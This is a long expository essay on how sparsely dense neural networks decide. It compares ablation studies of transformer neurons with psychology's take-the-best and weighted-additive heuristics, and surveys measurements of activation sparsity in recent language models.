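# Sparse effective computation inside dense neural networks

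## What would it mean for a neural network to decide frugally?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar units. Its designers choose how the units connect, and a training procedure then adjusts the strength of each connection until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The biggest networks have trillions of these connection strengths. Yet when such a network produces one output, such as the next word of a sentence, most of the network often seems to make little difference to the result. Researchers disagree about how far this is true, partly because they use the word "sparse" for at least four different properties.

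### How a network computes an output

The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear function f:

h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A widely used f is ReLU, which keeps positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. If three inputs all equal 1, with weights 2, 1 and −4 and no constant, the total is −1 and the neuron outputs 0, because the negative weight outweighs the two positive ones combined. If the −4 were −2.5, the two positive weights would outweigh it and the neuron would output 0.5. Without a nonlinearity such as ReLU, any stack of layers is equivalent to a single linear map (*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, 2025).

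The output h is the neuron's activation. Activations change with the input, whereas the weights are the same for every input once training ends. Training sets the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next.

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector of numbers for each token in the text, the residual stream, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which works on each token separately. Both take the stream as input and add their results back to it. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

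r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where a is the attention output and m the MLP output. From the last value of the stream the model computes a score for every possible next token.

A transformer's neurons sit in the middle of its MLP blocks. Each one adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a single neuron as a small push in a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the context. The five models that Li and Subramani (2026) examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* are small by current standards, at two to four billion weights, but each has between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

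To find out whether an output depends on a unit, researchers overwrite the unit's activation, which is called ablation, and measure how the output or the loss changes. They usually replace the activation with zero or with the unit's average over many inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates a component's output into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. A neuron with an activation near 5 on every input could therefore appear important under zero ablation, because later layers depend on the constant, but unimportant under mean ablation.

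The values used to replace removed components can strongly affect the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the replacement values hardly matter when researchers remove the components they have identified as important. When they keep only those components and replace everything else, the prediction survives in 33 percent of cases with zeros and in 3 percent with values from a different input. This is partly because zeroing the rest of the network also removes whatever counted against the prediction. Such an experiment can make a decision look simpler than it was by discarding the evidence against it.

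### One good reason, or many weak ones

The contrast between simple and exhaustive decisions comes from psychology. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) asked how a person might guess which of two German cities is larger. One method is to weigh every fact the person knows about both cities and add up the results. Another is to stop at the first good cue. For example, if only one of the cities has a soccer team in the top league, the person picks that city. Their version of the second method, take-the-best, checks cues from most to least reliable and stops at the first that distinguishes the cities. In their simulations, it matched or beat multiple regression and the other competing methods that used all the information.

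Psychologists call a decision rule compensatory if a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another, and noncompensatory if it can't. Gigerenzer and Goldstein classed neural networks as compensatory, along with regression and Bayesian models, because they take in all the available information and combine it with a lot of computation. At first glance, this seems right, since a neuron in a large transformer adds up thousands of weighted inputs, and the residual stream adds up the neurons' outputs.

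However, a system's choices are weak evidence of how it makes them. Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026), in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, simulated a chooser who picks between two job candidates by looking at one attribute each time, selected at random in proportion to its importance. Over many choices, a regression recovered much the same weights for this chooser as for one who averages all the attributes. The one-attribute chooser was less accurate (73 percent with three attributes), but a modified version closed most of that gap, so response times were needed to tell the two processes apart. The response times indicated that the human participants were weighing all the attributes, and doing so quickly.

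Researchers do not have to infer a network's decision process from its choices, because they can ablate parts of the network and measure the effect. In many of these experiments, the process looks surprisingly frugal. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B account almost completely for its choice between singular and plural verbs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied an Alibaba model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 percent.

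Neither result refutes Gigerenzer and Goldstein's classification. A decision can depend on few neurons but many cues, because each of those neurons has thousands of inputs. If a "plural subject" neuron's activation is the sum of a hundred weak cues, ablating it shows that the output depends on that one neuron, but the network weighed the cues one step earlier. Showing that an output needs few parts therefore doesn't show that it used few cues, and evidence about the parts is much easier to collect.

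### Four things that "sparse" can mean

Activation sparsity means that few of a network's units are active on any given input. With ReLU, inactive units can output exactly zero, because the function turns every negative total into zero. Most large language models use smoother functions, so researchers must choose how small an activation has to be to count as unused. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the largest share of activations that can be removed while the model keeps 99 percent of its accuracy. Different inputs may activate different units, so a network can be sparse on every input and still use all its neurons across many inputs.

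Weight sparsity means that most of a network's weights are zero, whatever the input. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. A zero weight contributes to no decision, so weight sparsity limits how many weights any single decision can depend on. A network with dense weights can still decide frugally, because even a weight far from zero contributes nothing when the activation it multiplies is zero. Gao and colleagues class mixture-of-experts models, the kind that Tigges and colleagues tested, as weight-dense because almost all their weights are nonzero, although any one token passes through only some of them.

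A third claim is that few units matter for one behaviour, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. Researchers call such a set of units, with the connections between them, a circuit. A behaviour is a family of decisions, so this claim is broader than one about a single decision and narrower than one about all decisions, and the three are easy to confuse. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani took the 10 percent of neurons with the highest importance scores and measured what share of that set also appeared in at least half of the other examples' sets. The median was about 4 percent. For whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the same measure gave 78 to 89 percent, depending on the scoring method. The neurons that mattered for one sum or quiz question were therefore mostly different from those that mattered for the next, so we can infer little from the number of neurons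 that matter for a single example about the number that matter for the whole task.

The last claim is that a single direction carries a behaviour. A direction is a fixed pattern across many activations, and a weighted sum measures how far a given activation vector lies along it. A familiar example, repeated in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. The direction is the same for every input, so the claim is about all decisions of a certain type, though each decision has its own position along it. The claim can also hold without any sparsity of units. If a direction has equal entries for all of 4,000 activations, a researcher who knows the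 direction can summarise them with one number, while a researcher who examines each unit separately has to add up 4,000 small contributions.

These properties vary more or less independently. Gao and colleagues' sparsest models kept one weight in a thousand but one activation in four, and an ordinary dense model may have the opposite pattern.

### Depending on little without computing little

In take-the-best, using less evidence means doing less work. A person who stops after checking for a soccer team never looks up whether the city has a university. A standard dense network has no such stopping point and computes every neuron for every token, including thousands whose outputs turn out not to matter. Researchers learn that these neurons did not matter only by ablating them afterwards.

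Turning sparse activations into less computation takes extra engineering. Many recent MLP blocks use three weight matrices: one sets how open each neuron's gate is, a second supplies the value that passes through the gate, and a third writes the result to the residual stream. *Stochastic activations* (2025) shows that if a fraction s of the gates are exactly zero, the work in the second and third matrices shrinks by that fraction. Counting each matrix as one unit of work, the total falls from 3 units to 3 − 2s. With 90 percent zeros that is 1.2 units, a saving of 60 percent. The saving can't exceed two thirds, because the network has to compute the whole first matrix to determine which gates are zero. Some methods avoid this limit by using a small predictor to choose which neurons to skip, but the predictor has to be trained and makes some mistakes. Mixture-of-experts models build the skipping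 into their architecture.

The electricity a network uses is a poor guide to how many things its decisions depend on, because a network built to depend on very little can still need a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers very quickly, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits that need solid blocks can do roughly 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else.

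### What hangs on the answer

Frugality matters partly because it affects whether people can understand neural networks. Developers design the training process and do not need to know what mechanisms it produces. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that understanding these mechanisms would allow better control and monitoring. They describe a method that starts by breaking a network into parts and asking what each part does. This method is far more practical if a given decision involves few parts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports the encouraging finding that many single weights in weight-sparse models have an explanation of their own, which is not the case in dense models.

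The outlook for dense models is more disputed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates from preliminary audits that about 90 percent of neurons in one open model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. That would make each neuron easier to understand, but a decision could still depend on many of them. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted the neurons each token needs when the permitted rise in loss is fixed at 2.9 percent. As Google's Gemma 3 models grow, the share of neurons needed falls, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation with 286,000 entries is too long for anyone to read, even if each entry is clear. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, likewise report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing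 many neurons, although most of those neurons are related to the fact.

The question also bears on an argument about what kind of agent training produces. On one view, trained systems act on learned rules of thumb that worked in training, and do not search for the action that maximises some quantity. Some cases fit this view. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. If most decisions inside large networks turned out to rest on one or two cues like these, the view would gain some support, since a system that compared the consequences of its options would presumably have to take more into account.

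The support would be limited, because frugality describes how a system reaches a decision, not what the decision aims at. The last step of take-the-best is itself a "maximizing rule for choice" that picks the option the cue favours. The whole procedure aims at a correct answer, and does about as well as regression. A chess program that stores the best move for every position with a handful of pieces plays those endgames perfectly with a single lookup per turn. A regression formula for house prices, by contrast, weighs twenty variables but has no goal.

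## When does a weighted sum decide like a one-reason rule?

A rule that stops at the first good reason often makes the same choice as one that adds up all the reasons. How often they agree depends on the weights and on which cue values occur together. Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum, so the same conditions affect when a network's output can match that of a one-reason rule.

### Take-the-best, tallying and weighing

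As Gigerenzer and Goldstein define it, take-the-best has five steps. For two cities, they are:

1. Recognition: if the person has heard of only one city, choose that one. If the person has heard of neither, guess. Otherwise go on.
2. Search: recall what the highest-ranked cue says about each city.
3. Discrimination: check whether the cue is positive for one city and negative or unknown for the other.
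4. Stopping: if so, stop searching. If not, return to step 2 with the next cue.
5. Choice: pick the city with the positive value, or guess if no cue discriminates.

The ranking follows cue validity, which is the share of pairs in which a cue picks the larger city, counting only the pairs it discriminates. Having a top-league soccer team has a validity of 87 percent. Being the national capital has a validity of 100 percent, but it discriminates in only 2 percent of pairs, so which cue is "best" depends partly on the definition. In *Simple Trees in Complex Forests*, Schulz, Speekenbrink and Meder (2016) had a program learn the order from feedback, and its top cues, such as having an intercity train line, combined good validity with frequent use.

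Tallying ignores the ranking and counts the positive cues for each city. The weighted additive rule multiplies each cue value by a weight and compares the totals. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's version uses the validities as weights and scores a positive value as 1, a negative value as −1 and an unknown value as 0.

In one of their examples, the rules pick different cities. A person recognises both cities, and recognition has a validity of 0.8. Five further cues have validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.51. City a is positive on the first cue, negative on the third and unknown on the rest. City b is negative on the first and fourth cues, positive on the second and third, and unknown on the fifth. Take-the-best stops at the first cue and picks a. Tallying picks b, which has three positive values to a's two, counting recognition. The weighted additive rule gives a 0.8 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.0 and b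 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.8, so it picks a, as take-the-best does. But if the person learned that b is positive on the fifth and weakest cue, b's total would rise to 1.31 and the weighted additive rule would switch to b, while take-the-best would still pick a.

In the full competition, take-the-best was right 65.8 percent of the time, regression 65.7 percent and tallying 65.6 percent. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 cue values out of as many as 20. The weighted additive rule was right only 62.3 percent of the time because it allowed several small negative facts to outweigh one strong cue, recognition. It sometimes ranked a city the person had never heard of above a familiar city that had several negative cue values. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein gave recognition absolute priority, this compensation was no longer possible and the gap disappeared.

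### When the smaller weights cannot catch up

Pachur (2022) classifies both tallying and weighted addition as compensatory because they take all the cues into account. This classification is based on procedure, and a weighted sum that includes every cue can still have weights so unequal that the weaker cues never change the outcome.

To compare options A and B, a linear rule computes

D = w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + … + wₖΔxₖ

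where Δxᵢ is the difference between A and B on cue i, and the weights are positive and run from largest to smallest. The rule picks A if D is positive and B if D is negative. Suppose that each cue is either present or absent, so that every Δxᵢ is 1, 0 or −1. The weights are noncompensatory if each one exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones:

wᵢ > wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂ + … + wₖ

When each weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, the linear rule always makes the same choice as the lexicographic rule that goes through the cues from largest weight to smallest and stops at the first that discriminates. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, credits this result to Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage. The first discriminating cue adds its full weight to one side, and the later cues cannot outweigh it even if they all favour the other side. With weights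 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, the top cue beats the other three by 8 to 7. Conversely, if some weight does not exceed the sum of the smaller ones, the cues with smaller weights can together tie with or outweigh that cue.

The condition becomes much harder to meet as the number of cues grows, because the weights have to roughly double from each cue to the next larger one. With 21 cues, the largest weight must be more than 500,000 times the smallest. With 1,000 cues, it must be more than 2⁹⁹⁸ times the smallest, but 32-bit floating-point numbers span a factor of only about 2²⁷⁷. A neuron with a thousand nonzero weights in that format and present-or-absent inputs therefore cannot have noncompensatory weights. If it ever decides on one reason, it must do so because of the particular inputs it receives in that case.

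Such cases can be common. For example, the weights 4, 3, 3 and 2 are clearly compensatory. If every cue favours either A or B, there are 16 possible patterns. The table lists the eight in which the top cue favours A, and the other eight are their mirror images.

| Weaker cues that also favour A | Patterns | D | Compared with the top cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 and 2 | 1 | 12 | agrees |
| 3 and 3 | 1 | 8 | agrees |
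| 3 and 2 | 2 | 6 | agrees |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | agrees |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | tie |
| none | 1 | −4 | reversed |

Over all 16 patterns, the weighted sum agrees with the top cue in 12, ties in 2 and disagrees in 2. An observer who saw only a few of these decisions could easily conclude that they depend on the top cue alone.

Any four weights would give at least 12 agreements, provided the top one is strictly the largest. Suppose we go through the cues from heaviest to lightest, keeping a running count of how many have favoured A minus how many have favoured B. If the count never falls below zero, each cue for B can be paired with an earlier cue for A that weighs at least as much, so B can't come out ahead. This property, called cumulative dominance, holds for one side or the other in all 12 cases of agreement.

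A weighted sum is less likely to agree with a one-reason rule when there are many cues of similar weight. With 101 independent cues of equal weight, any one of them agrees with the majority only about 54 percent of the time. So a sum over thousands of inputs will regularly agree with its largest term only if the terms are very unequal or tend to have the same sign.

When cues vary in degree, comparing weights is not enough, because each cue's contribution is wᵢΔxᵢ. With weights 8 and 4, a difference of 0.1 on the top cue contributes 0.8, while a difference of 1 on the weaker cue contributes 4. Take-the-best also needs changing, because two options almost never have exactly the same value on a continuous cue, so the top cue nearly always decides, however trivial the difference. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, let their model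 learn the minimum difference that counts on each cue. This improved accuracy considerably on a dataset about cars' fuel economy and reduced it modestly on two others. Most activations in a network also vary in degree, so a large weight alone is poor evidence that an input decided the outcome.

### How often one cue is enough in natural data

Şimşek measured how common these favourable conditions are in 51 datasets from fields including medicine, ecology, sports and business. Each dataset had 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 attributes, and the task was to predict which of two objects scores higher on an outcome. Şimşek fitted a linear rule by regression, with a penalty on large weights, and tested it on pairs of objects not used in the fitting. A second version of each dataset turned the numeric attributes into present-or-absent cues by splitting them at their medians. The figures below are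 averages across datasets.

| | Numeric data | Present-or-absent data |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with simple dominance (no cue favours the losing side) | 25% | 51% |
| Pairs with cumulative dominance | 58% | 87% |
| Pairs where the first discriminating cue gives the linear rule's choice | 83% | 93% |
| Linear rules with noncompensatory weights | not applicable | 17% |

The last two rows matter most. Noncompensatory weights were rare, and in 32 of the 51 datasets fewer than 1 percent of the fitted rules had them. Yet the first discriminating cue nearly always gave the same answer as the whole sum. In the present-or-absent data, most of this agreement was unavoidable because cumulative dominance, which forces the two rules to agree, held in 87 percent of pairs. The median one-reason rule was 96 percent as accurate as the linear rule on numeric data and equally accurate on the split data.

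Datasets varied a lot around these averages, and in the least favourable numeric dataset the first discriminating cue matched the linear rule in only 49 percent of pairs. The one-reason rules also took their cue order from the fitted regression, so each decision was frugal only after a learning stage that had used all the attributes. Şimşek points out that the results show that simple heuristics can succeed by imitating a linear rule, but do not show whether any particular heuristic, with its own cue order, does so.

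### Simple rules as extreme settings of a learner

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) places heuristics and weighted sums on one scale, though parts of the literature treat them as rivals. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, an assumption about which weights are plausible, and revises it using data. In the paper's first model, the learner knows in advance which way each cue points. The prior for each weight is half of a bell curve, starting at zero, with a width η. If η is very large, the prior has almost no influence and the result is essentially ordinary regression. As η shrinks, the prior pushes all the weights towards zero, and their ratios approach 1. The choice between two options depends only on these ratios, so in the limit every cue counts equally, which is called tallying.

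Take-the-best needs a different prior, one that suppresses what the learner knows about the overlap between cues. In the limit, each cue has a weight of 2v − 1, where v is its validity, so the soccer cue would have a weight of 0.74. The model then chooses using only the cue with the largest output. Parpart and colleagues supply this last step as part of the decision rule. The extreme prior explains the cues' weights but not why the decision should rest on a single cue.

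In simulations on 20 datasets, priors of intermediate strength always performed best in both models. In the first model, this held for training sets of 10, 20 and 115 comparisons. Parpart and colleagues conclude that simple rules do well because they build in sensible assumptions, and that ignoring information is never the best policy when using it takes no extra effort. They also reproduced earlier findings that take-the-best can beat regression, using house prices and 20 training comparisons, but regression did better with 100.

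The conclusion depends on there being no penalty for using more information. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, considers an agent that is unsure how reliable its evidence is, and penalizes it for growing more committed as it takes in more cues. Bogdan proves that if the agent's uncertainty is great enough, the best policy is to stop after a limited number of strong cues, and that under a further condition this policy makes the same choice as take-the-best in every case. The two results are compatible because they describe learners that face different penalties.

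There is some direct evidence on whether trained neural networks arrive at such rules. Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where do Heuristics come from?*, used recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, to model people as learning an approximation to the best strategy under limited resources. Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2020), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, developed the idea for choices between two options, training networks on many such problems while limiting how much information the weights could hold. When the ranking of the attributes was known, the networks came to make one-reason decisions. When only the attributes' directions were known, they weighted the attributes equally, and when neither was known, they used weighted combinations of several attributes.

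This weakens the view that neural networks are compensatory by nature, which is how Gigerenzer and Goldstein classed them. The same kind of network can learn a one-reason strategy or a compensatory one, depending on its training. Neither strategy saves computation, though, because an ordinary recurrent network, like other dense networks, has no stopping point.

### The same choices from different processes

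Because the rules agree so often, choices alone reveal little about the process behind them, as Atun and colleagues' simulated choosers showed. Parpart and colleagues apply this objection to the psychological evidence, arguing that heuristics may fit people's choices only because they closely mimic a more sophisticated strategy. *Heuristics from bounded meta learned inference* (2022), the published version of Binz and colleagues' work, acknowledges that the evidence that people use heuristics is mixed. The Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting?* describes an experiment on fast choices in which the weighted additive rule was the best fit for 59 percent of participants and take-the-best for 29 percent. The weighted additive group was more accurate and no slower, so a fast choice doesn't reliably indicate a simple process either.

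Even experiments designed to separate theories of choice can leave this ambiguity unresolved. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models propose theories of choice, design experiments to tell them apart and run the experiments on people online. After ten experiments with 250 participants in total, the system finished with two theories that give quite different accounts of what goes on in someone's head. One is a single weighted sum in which each weight is the cue's validity raised to a power that differs from person to person. A power near 0 makes the weights equal, as in tallying, and a power of 1 leaves the validities as they are. A large enough power reproduces take-the-best. For validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a power of 5 is enough, because the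 weights become about 0.59, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.08, and each exceeds the sum of those after it. According to the other theory, people switch at random between take-the-best and a weighted sum.

### Testing whether the weaker cues could have reversed the decision

A more informative test is to change the weaker contributions to a single decision, first one at a time and then together, and see whether the decision reverses. The changes have to make these contributions count against the decision, because deleting them reveals much less.

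Suppose all four cues favour A. With weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, reversing all three weaker cues still leaves A ahead by 8 to 7, so no combination of them can change the decision. With weights 4, 3, 3 and 2, reversing any one weaker cue leaves A ahead by at least 9 to 3, but reversing all three makes B the winner by 8 to 4. Reversing the weaker cues together therefore reveals a difference between the two sets of weights that reversing them one at a time does not.

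Setting the three weaker contributions to zero does not distinguish the two sets of weights, because the top cue is left unopposed and A wins under both. This deletion also leaves the decision unchanged in all 12 patterns where the weights 4, 3, 3 and 2 agree with the top cue. Such an ablation experiment would show that the top cue is sufficient for the decision, but the weaker cues could still overrule it on a different input. Flipping one weaker cue at a time works better but still misses most cases. It can reverse the decision in 4 of the 12 patterns and produce a tie in another 4, but it has no effect on the choice in the remaining 4. Setting all the weaker cues against the top one reverses the decision in all 12.

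Deleting cues one at a time can also hide their joint effect. When the three weaker cues outweigh the top one by 8 to 4, deleting any one of them leaves the other two ahead, by 5 to 4 or 6 to 4. Each weaker cue therefore looks irrelevant when tested individually, although together the three decided the outcome.

The test requires a judgement about which changes are realistic, because a researcher can set an activation to almost any value, and a large enough value will reverse nearly any decision. A sensible limit is the range of values that the contribution takes on other inputs. Combinations of values should also be realistic. Some cues always occur together in the data, so the weaker cues may never jointly oppose the strongest one. A reversal that requires them to do so is evidence about the weights, but little evidence about how the network behaves in use. The best evidence against a one-reason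 rule is a real input on which the weaker contributions oppose the strongest and outweigh it.

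## How many neurons does one prediction need?

Whether weak contributions could outweigh a strong one depends partly on how many weak ones there are. In a transformer's MLP blocks, this depends on how many neurons the model needs for its prediction at one token. In some models, researchers can get this number directly from the activations. In most current models, neurons almost never output exactly zero, so researchers have to run an experiment to find it.

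### Exact zeros and near zeros

The original transformer used a simple kind of neuron with two sets of weights, one for reading the residual stream x and one for writing to it. Leaving out constants, a layer of these neurons computes

MLP(x) = Σ ReLU(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

where kᵢ · x is neuron i's weighted sum of its inputs and vᵢ is the vector it adds to the stream. If the weighted sum is zero or negative, the activation is exactly zero and the neuron adds nothing. To find out how many neurons took part, one counts the nonzero activations.

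Most current language models use gated neurons, which have a third set of weights. In the common version, SwiGLU, a layer computes

MLP(x) = Σ SiLU(gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x) vᵢ, with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The first factor is the gate and the second is the value that passes through it. SiLU is a smoothed ReLU. For large positive z it returns almost exactly z, and for negative z it returns a small negative number (−0.27 at z = −1 and −0.03 at z = −5). It is zero only at z = 0, so strictly speaking, nearly every gated neuron contributes to every prediction.

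A nearly closed gate can still produce a non-negligible activation. If the gate's weighted sum is −2 and the value is −3, SiLU gives −0.24 and the activation is about +0.72. Many interpretability researchers still treat the negative range as inactive, as it was with ReLU. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) argues instead, as its title indicates, that this range helps models handle grammar.

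Researchers measure sparsity in a gated model by zeroing the weak activations and checking how the loss or accuracy changes, so they need a rule for what counts as weak. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* ranks the activations by absolute value and keeps the largest until they make up a fraction p of the total. For example, the absolute values of 5, −3, 1, 0.5 and −0.5 add up to 10. With p = 0.8, the rule keeps the first two activations and drops the other three, for a sparsity of 60 percent. Sparsity measured this way depends on how much worse the researchers let the model perform, so it isn't directly comparable with a count of exact zeros.

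### Lazy neurons

Li, You and colleagues made the classic measurements of exact zeros in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2023, first released in 2022). They trained T5, a Google language model that fills gaps in text, and ViT, an image classifier, using ReLU in both. ViT normally uses a smooth activation function, and switching to ReLU lowered its accuracy only from 47.78 to 47.58 percent. The standard versions of both models had 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer.

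Before training, about half the activations were nonzero, as expected from random weights. After training, an average of 2.7 percent were nonzero in T5, or about 83 neurons per layer. The share ranged from 1.1 percent in the sparsest layer to 12.0 percent in the densest. In ViT, the average was 6.3 percent, or about 194 neurons per layer.

In the first layer of a trained T5, different tokens used different neurons, rather than all relying on the same few. Li and colleagues ran 800 texts, about 410,000 tokens, through the model and recorded how often each neuron in that layer was active. A few were active about half the time and 93.5 percent were active less than a tenth of the time, but none was always off.

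Larger models had a smaller percentage of active neurons. In the middle layers of a 32-layer T5, fewer than 1 percent of activations were nonzero. But when Li and colleagues widened the layers and kept the depth fixed, the number of active neurons rose even as the percentage fell. Later measurements on much larger models showed the same pattern.

They then looked for the cause by removing one candidate at a time, and sparsity emerged in every case. They replaced the labels with random ones, because meaningful labels might help a network sort its images into a compact scheme. Even when every label was random, fewer than 10 percent of the neurons in each layer were active. They replaced the images with random pixels, in case sparsity came from a simple structure underlying natural images. They also trained on an endless supply of new random images and labels, which left nothing to memorise,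 in case the network had enough spare capacity to memorise its training set with few neurons.

This left the training process itself as a possible explanation. For a simplified network, Li and colleagues showed mathematically that the first steps of training push activations down. For example, when a network chooses between two answers, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the right answer's score minus the wrong one's. A network that favours neither answer has d = 0 and a loss of 0.69. If an untrained neuron is equally likely to add +2 or −2 to d, the loss becomes 0.13 or 2.13, an average of 1.13. Random contributions like this raise the loss on average, so training can lower it by turning the neurons down. Once a ReLU neuron's weighted sum is negative on some input, that input no longer changes the neuron's weights, so it cannot directly turn the neuron back up.

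The argument covers only the start of training, and *Universal Properties* cites two other explanations from 2023. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute sparsity to the noise from training in large steps. Peng and colleagues attribute it to training's tendency to reach solutions where small changes to the weights barely alter the loss.

On any of these accounts, a low share of active neurons is poor evidence that a network has learned to rely on its best cues. Most neurons are also inactive in a network trained on random labels, which has no good cues to learn.

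### Recent models

ReLU is partly back in use, often in a squared form that keeps the exact zeros. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that 92.73 percent of activations in the MLP layers of Nvidia's Nemotron-H-8B, which uses squared ReLU, were zero. The share hardly varied across 256 batches of text, with a minimum of 91.76 percent. In a smaller model with 162 million parameters, it rose from about 50 to 82 percent during training. Zhu and colleagues used the zeros to store activations more compactly, which reduced the memory needed per token in training by about 30 percent, but the network still did the full multiplication, including the zeros.

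These models were not trained to be sparse, but Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained for sparsity in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*. They used gated neurons with ReLU on the gates and added an L1 penalty, a constant times the average absolute activation, to the loss. Training then favors keeping an activation only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than it adds to the penalty.

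The paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model had 5,632 neurons per layer. Without the penalty, an average of 911 were active (16 percent). With the recommended penalty, the average was below 30, or about half of one percent. Accuracy over seven tasks went from 46.4 to 46.2 percent, within the random variation between training runs. With a penalty 1.5 times as large, the loss was still within 2 percent of the original, but performance began to decline with penalties stronger than that.

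In these models, the average number of active neurons per layer fell from 39 at half a billion parameters to 24 at two billion. Increasing a model's size therefore does not have to increase the number of active neurons, at least over this modest range and when training penalises activity.

The number of active neurons varied widely between tokens. In many layers, the maximum for a single token was more than ten times the average. The model used more neurons when the next token was harder to predict. Pieces of contractions such as "doesn", whose next token is rarely in doubt, and fragments of web addresses such as "doi" and "nih" activated the fewest. Words that indicate a passage's topic, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", activated many more, as did the first few tokens of a text, where the model has little context.

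Models trained in the ordinary way tolerate less sparsity. In *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest inputs to every weight matrix, including those in the attention blocks. In Llama 3 8B, zeroing 25 percent of the inputs raised the loss by about 1 percent, zeroing 50 percent raised it by 11 percent, and zeroing 60 percent raised it by 28 percent. The loss rose less in Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B, but it also climbed quickly beyond 50 percent. These loss figures are the logarithms of the perplexities reported in the paper.

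Xu and colleagues repaired part of this damage by training just one constant vector for each affected layer and adding it back regardless of the input. In Llama 3 8B, this undid about 30 percent of the rise in loss at 50 percent sparsity and 35 percent at 60 percent sparsity. So, as with zero ablation in general, some of the apparent dependence on weak activations is dependence on their usual total, which carries no information about the current token. A count based on zeroing therefore overstates how many neurons carry information specific to a given prediction.

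*Universal Properties* reports that the share of activations a model can lose tends to grow with model size in the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. This share also varied a lot between tasks and was usually larger on tasks the models were better at.

### Clean neurons

Goodfire, an interpretability company, published the neuron study by Tigges and colleagues in November 2026. The model they studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, routes each token to selected experts and also has one shared expert that is always on. The selected experts have a total of 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 of these with the strongest activations and zeroed the rest, which caused the 2.9 percent rise in loss. They left the shared expert unchanged.

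The study describes the effect on the model's abilities as modest, but it varied between abilities. One part of the study is about restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which suggests that the simple cut had damaged it. These are presumably activations in which gate and value are both negative, so their product is positive, as in the example of −2 and −3. If so, reasoning depends partly on neurons that a researcher used to ReLU would have considered off. It would also mean that activation strength is an imperfect guide to which neurons matter.

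Most neurons had most of their influence when strongly active. Tigges and colleagues place the important range above the 97th percentile of a neuron's activations and below the 3rd, which together cover about 6 percent of activations. Neurons were also easiest to describe in this range. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they reversed 73 percent of the recoverable damage.

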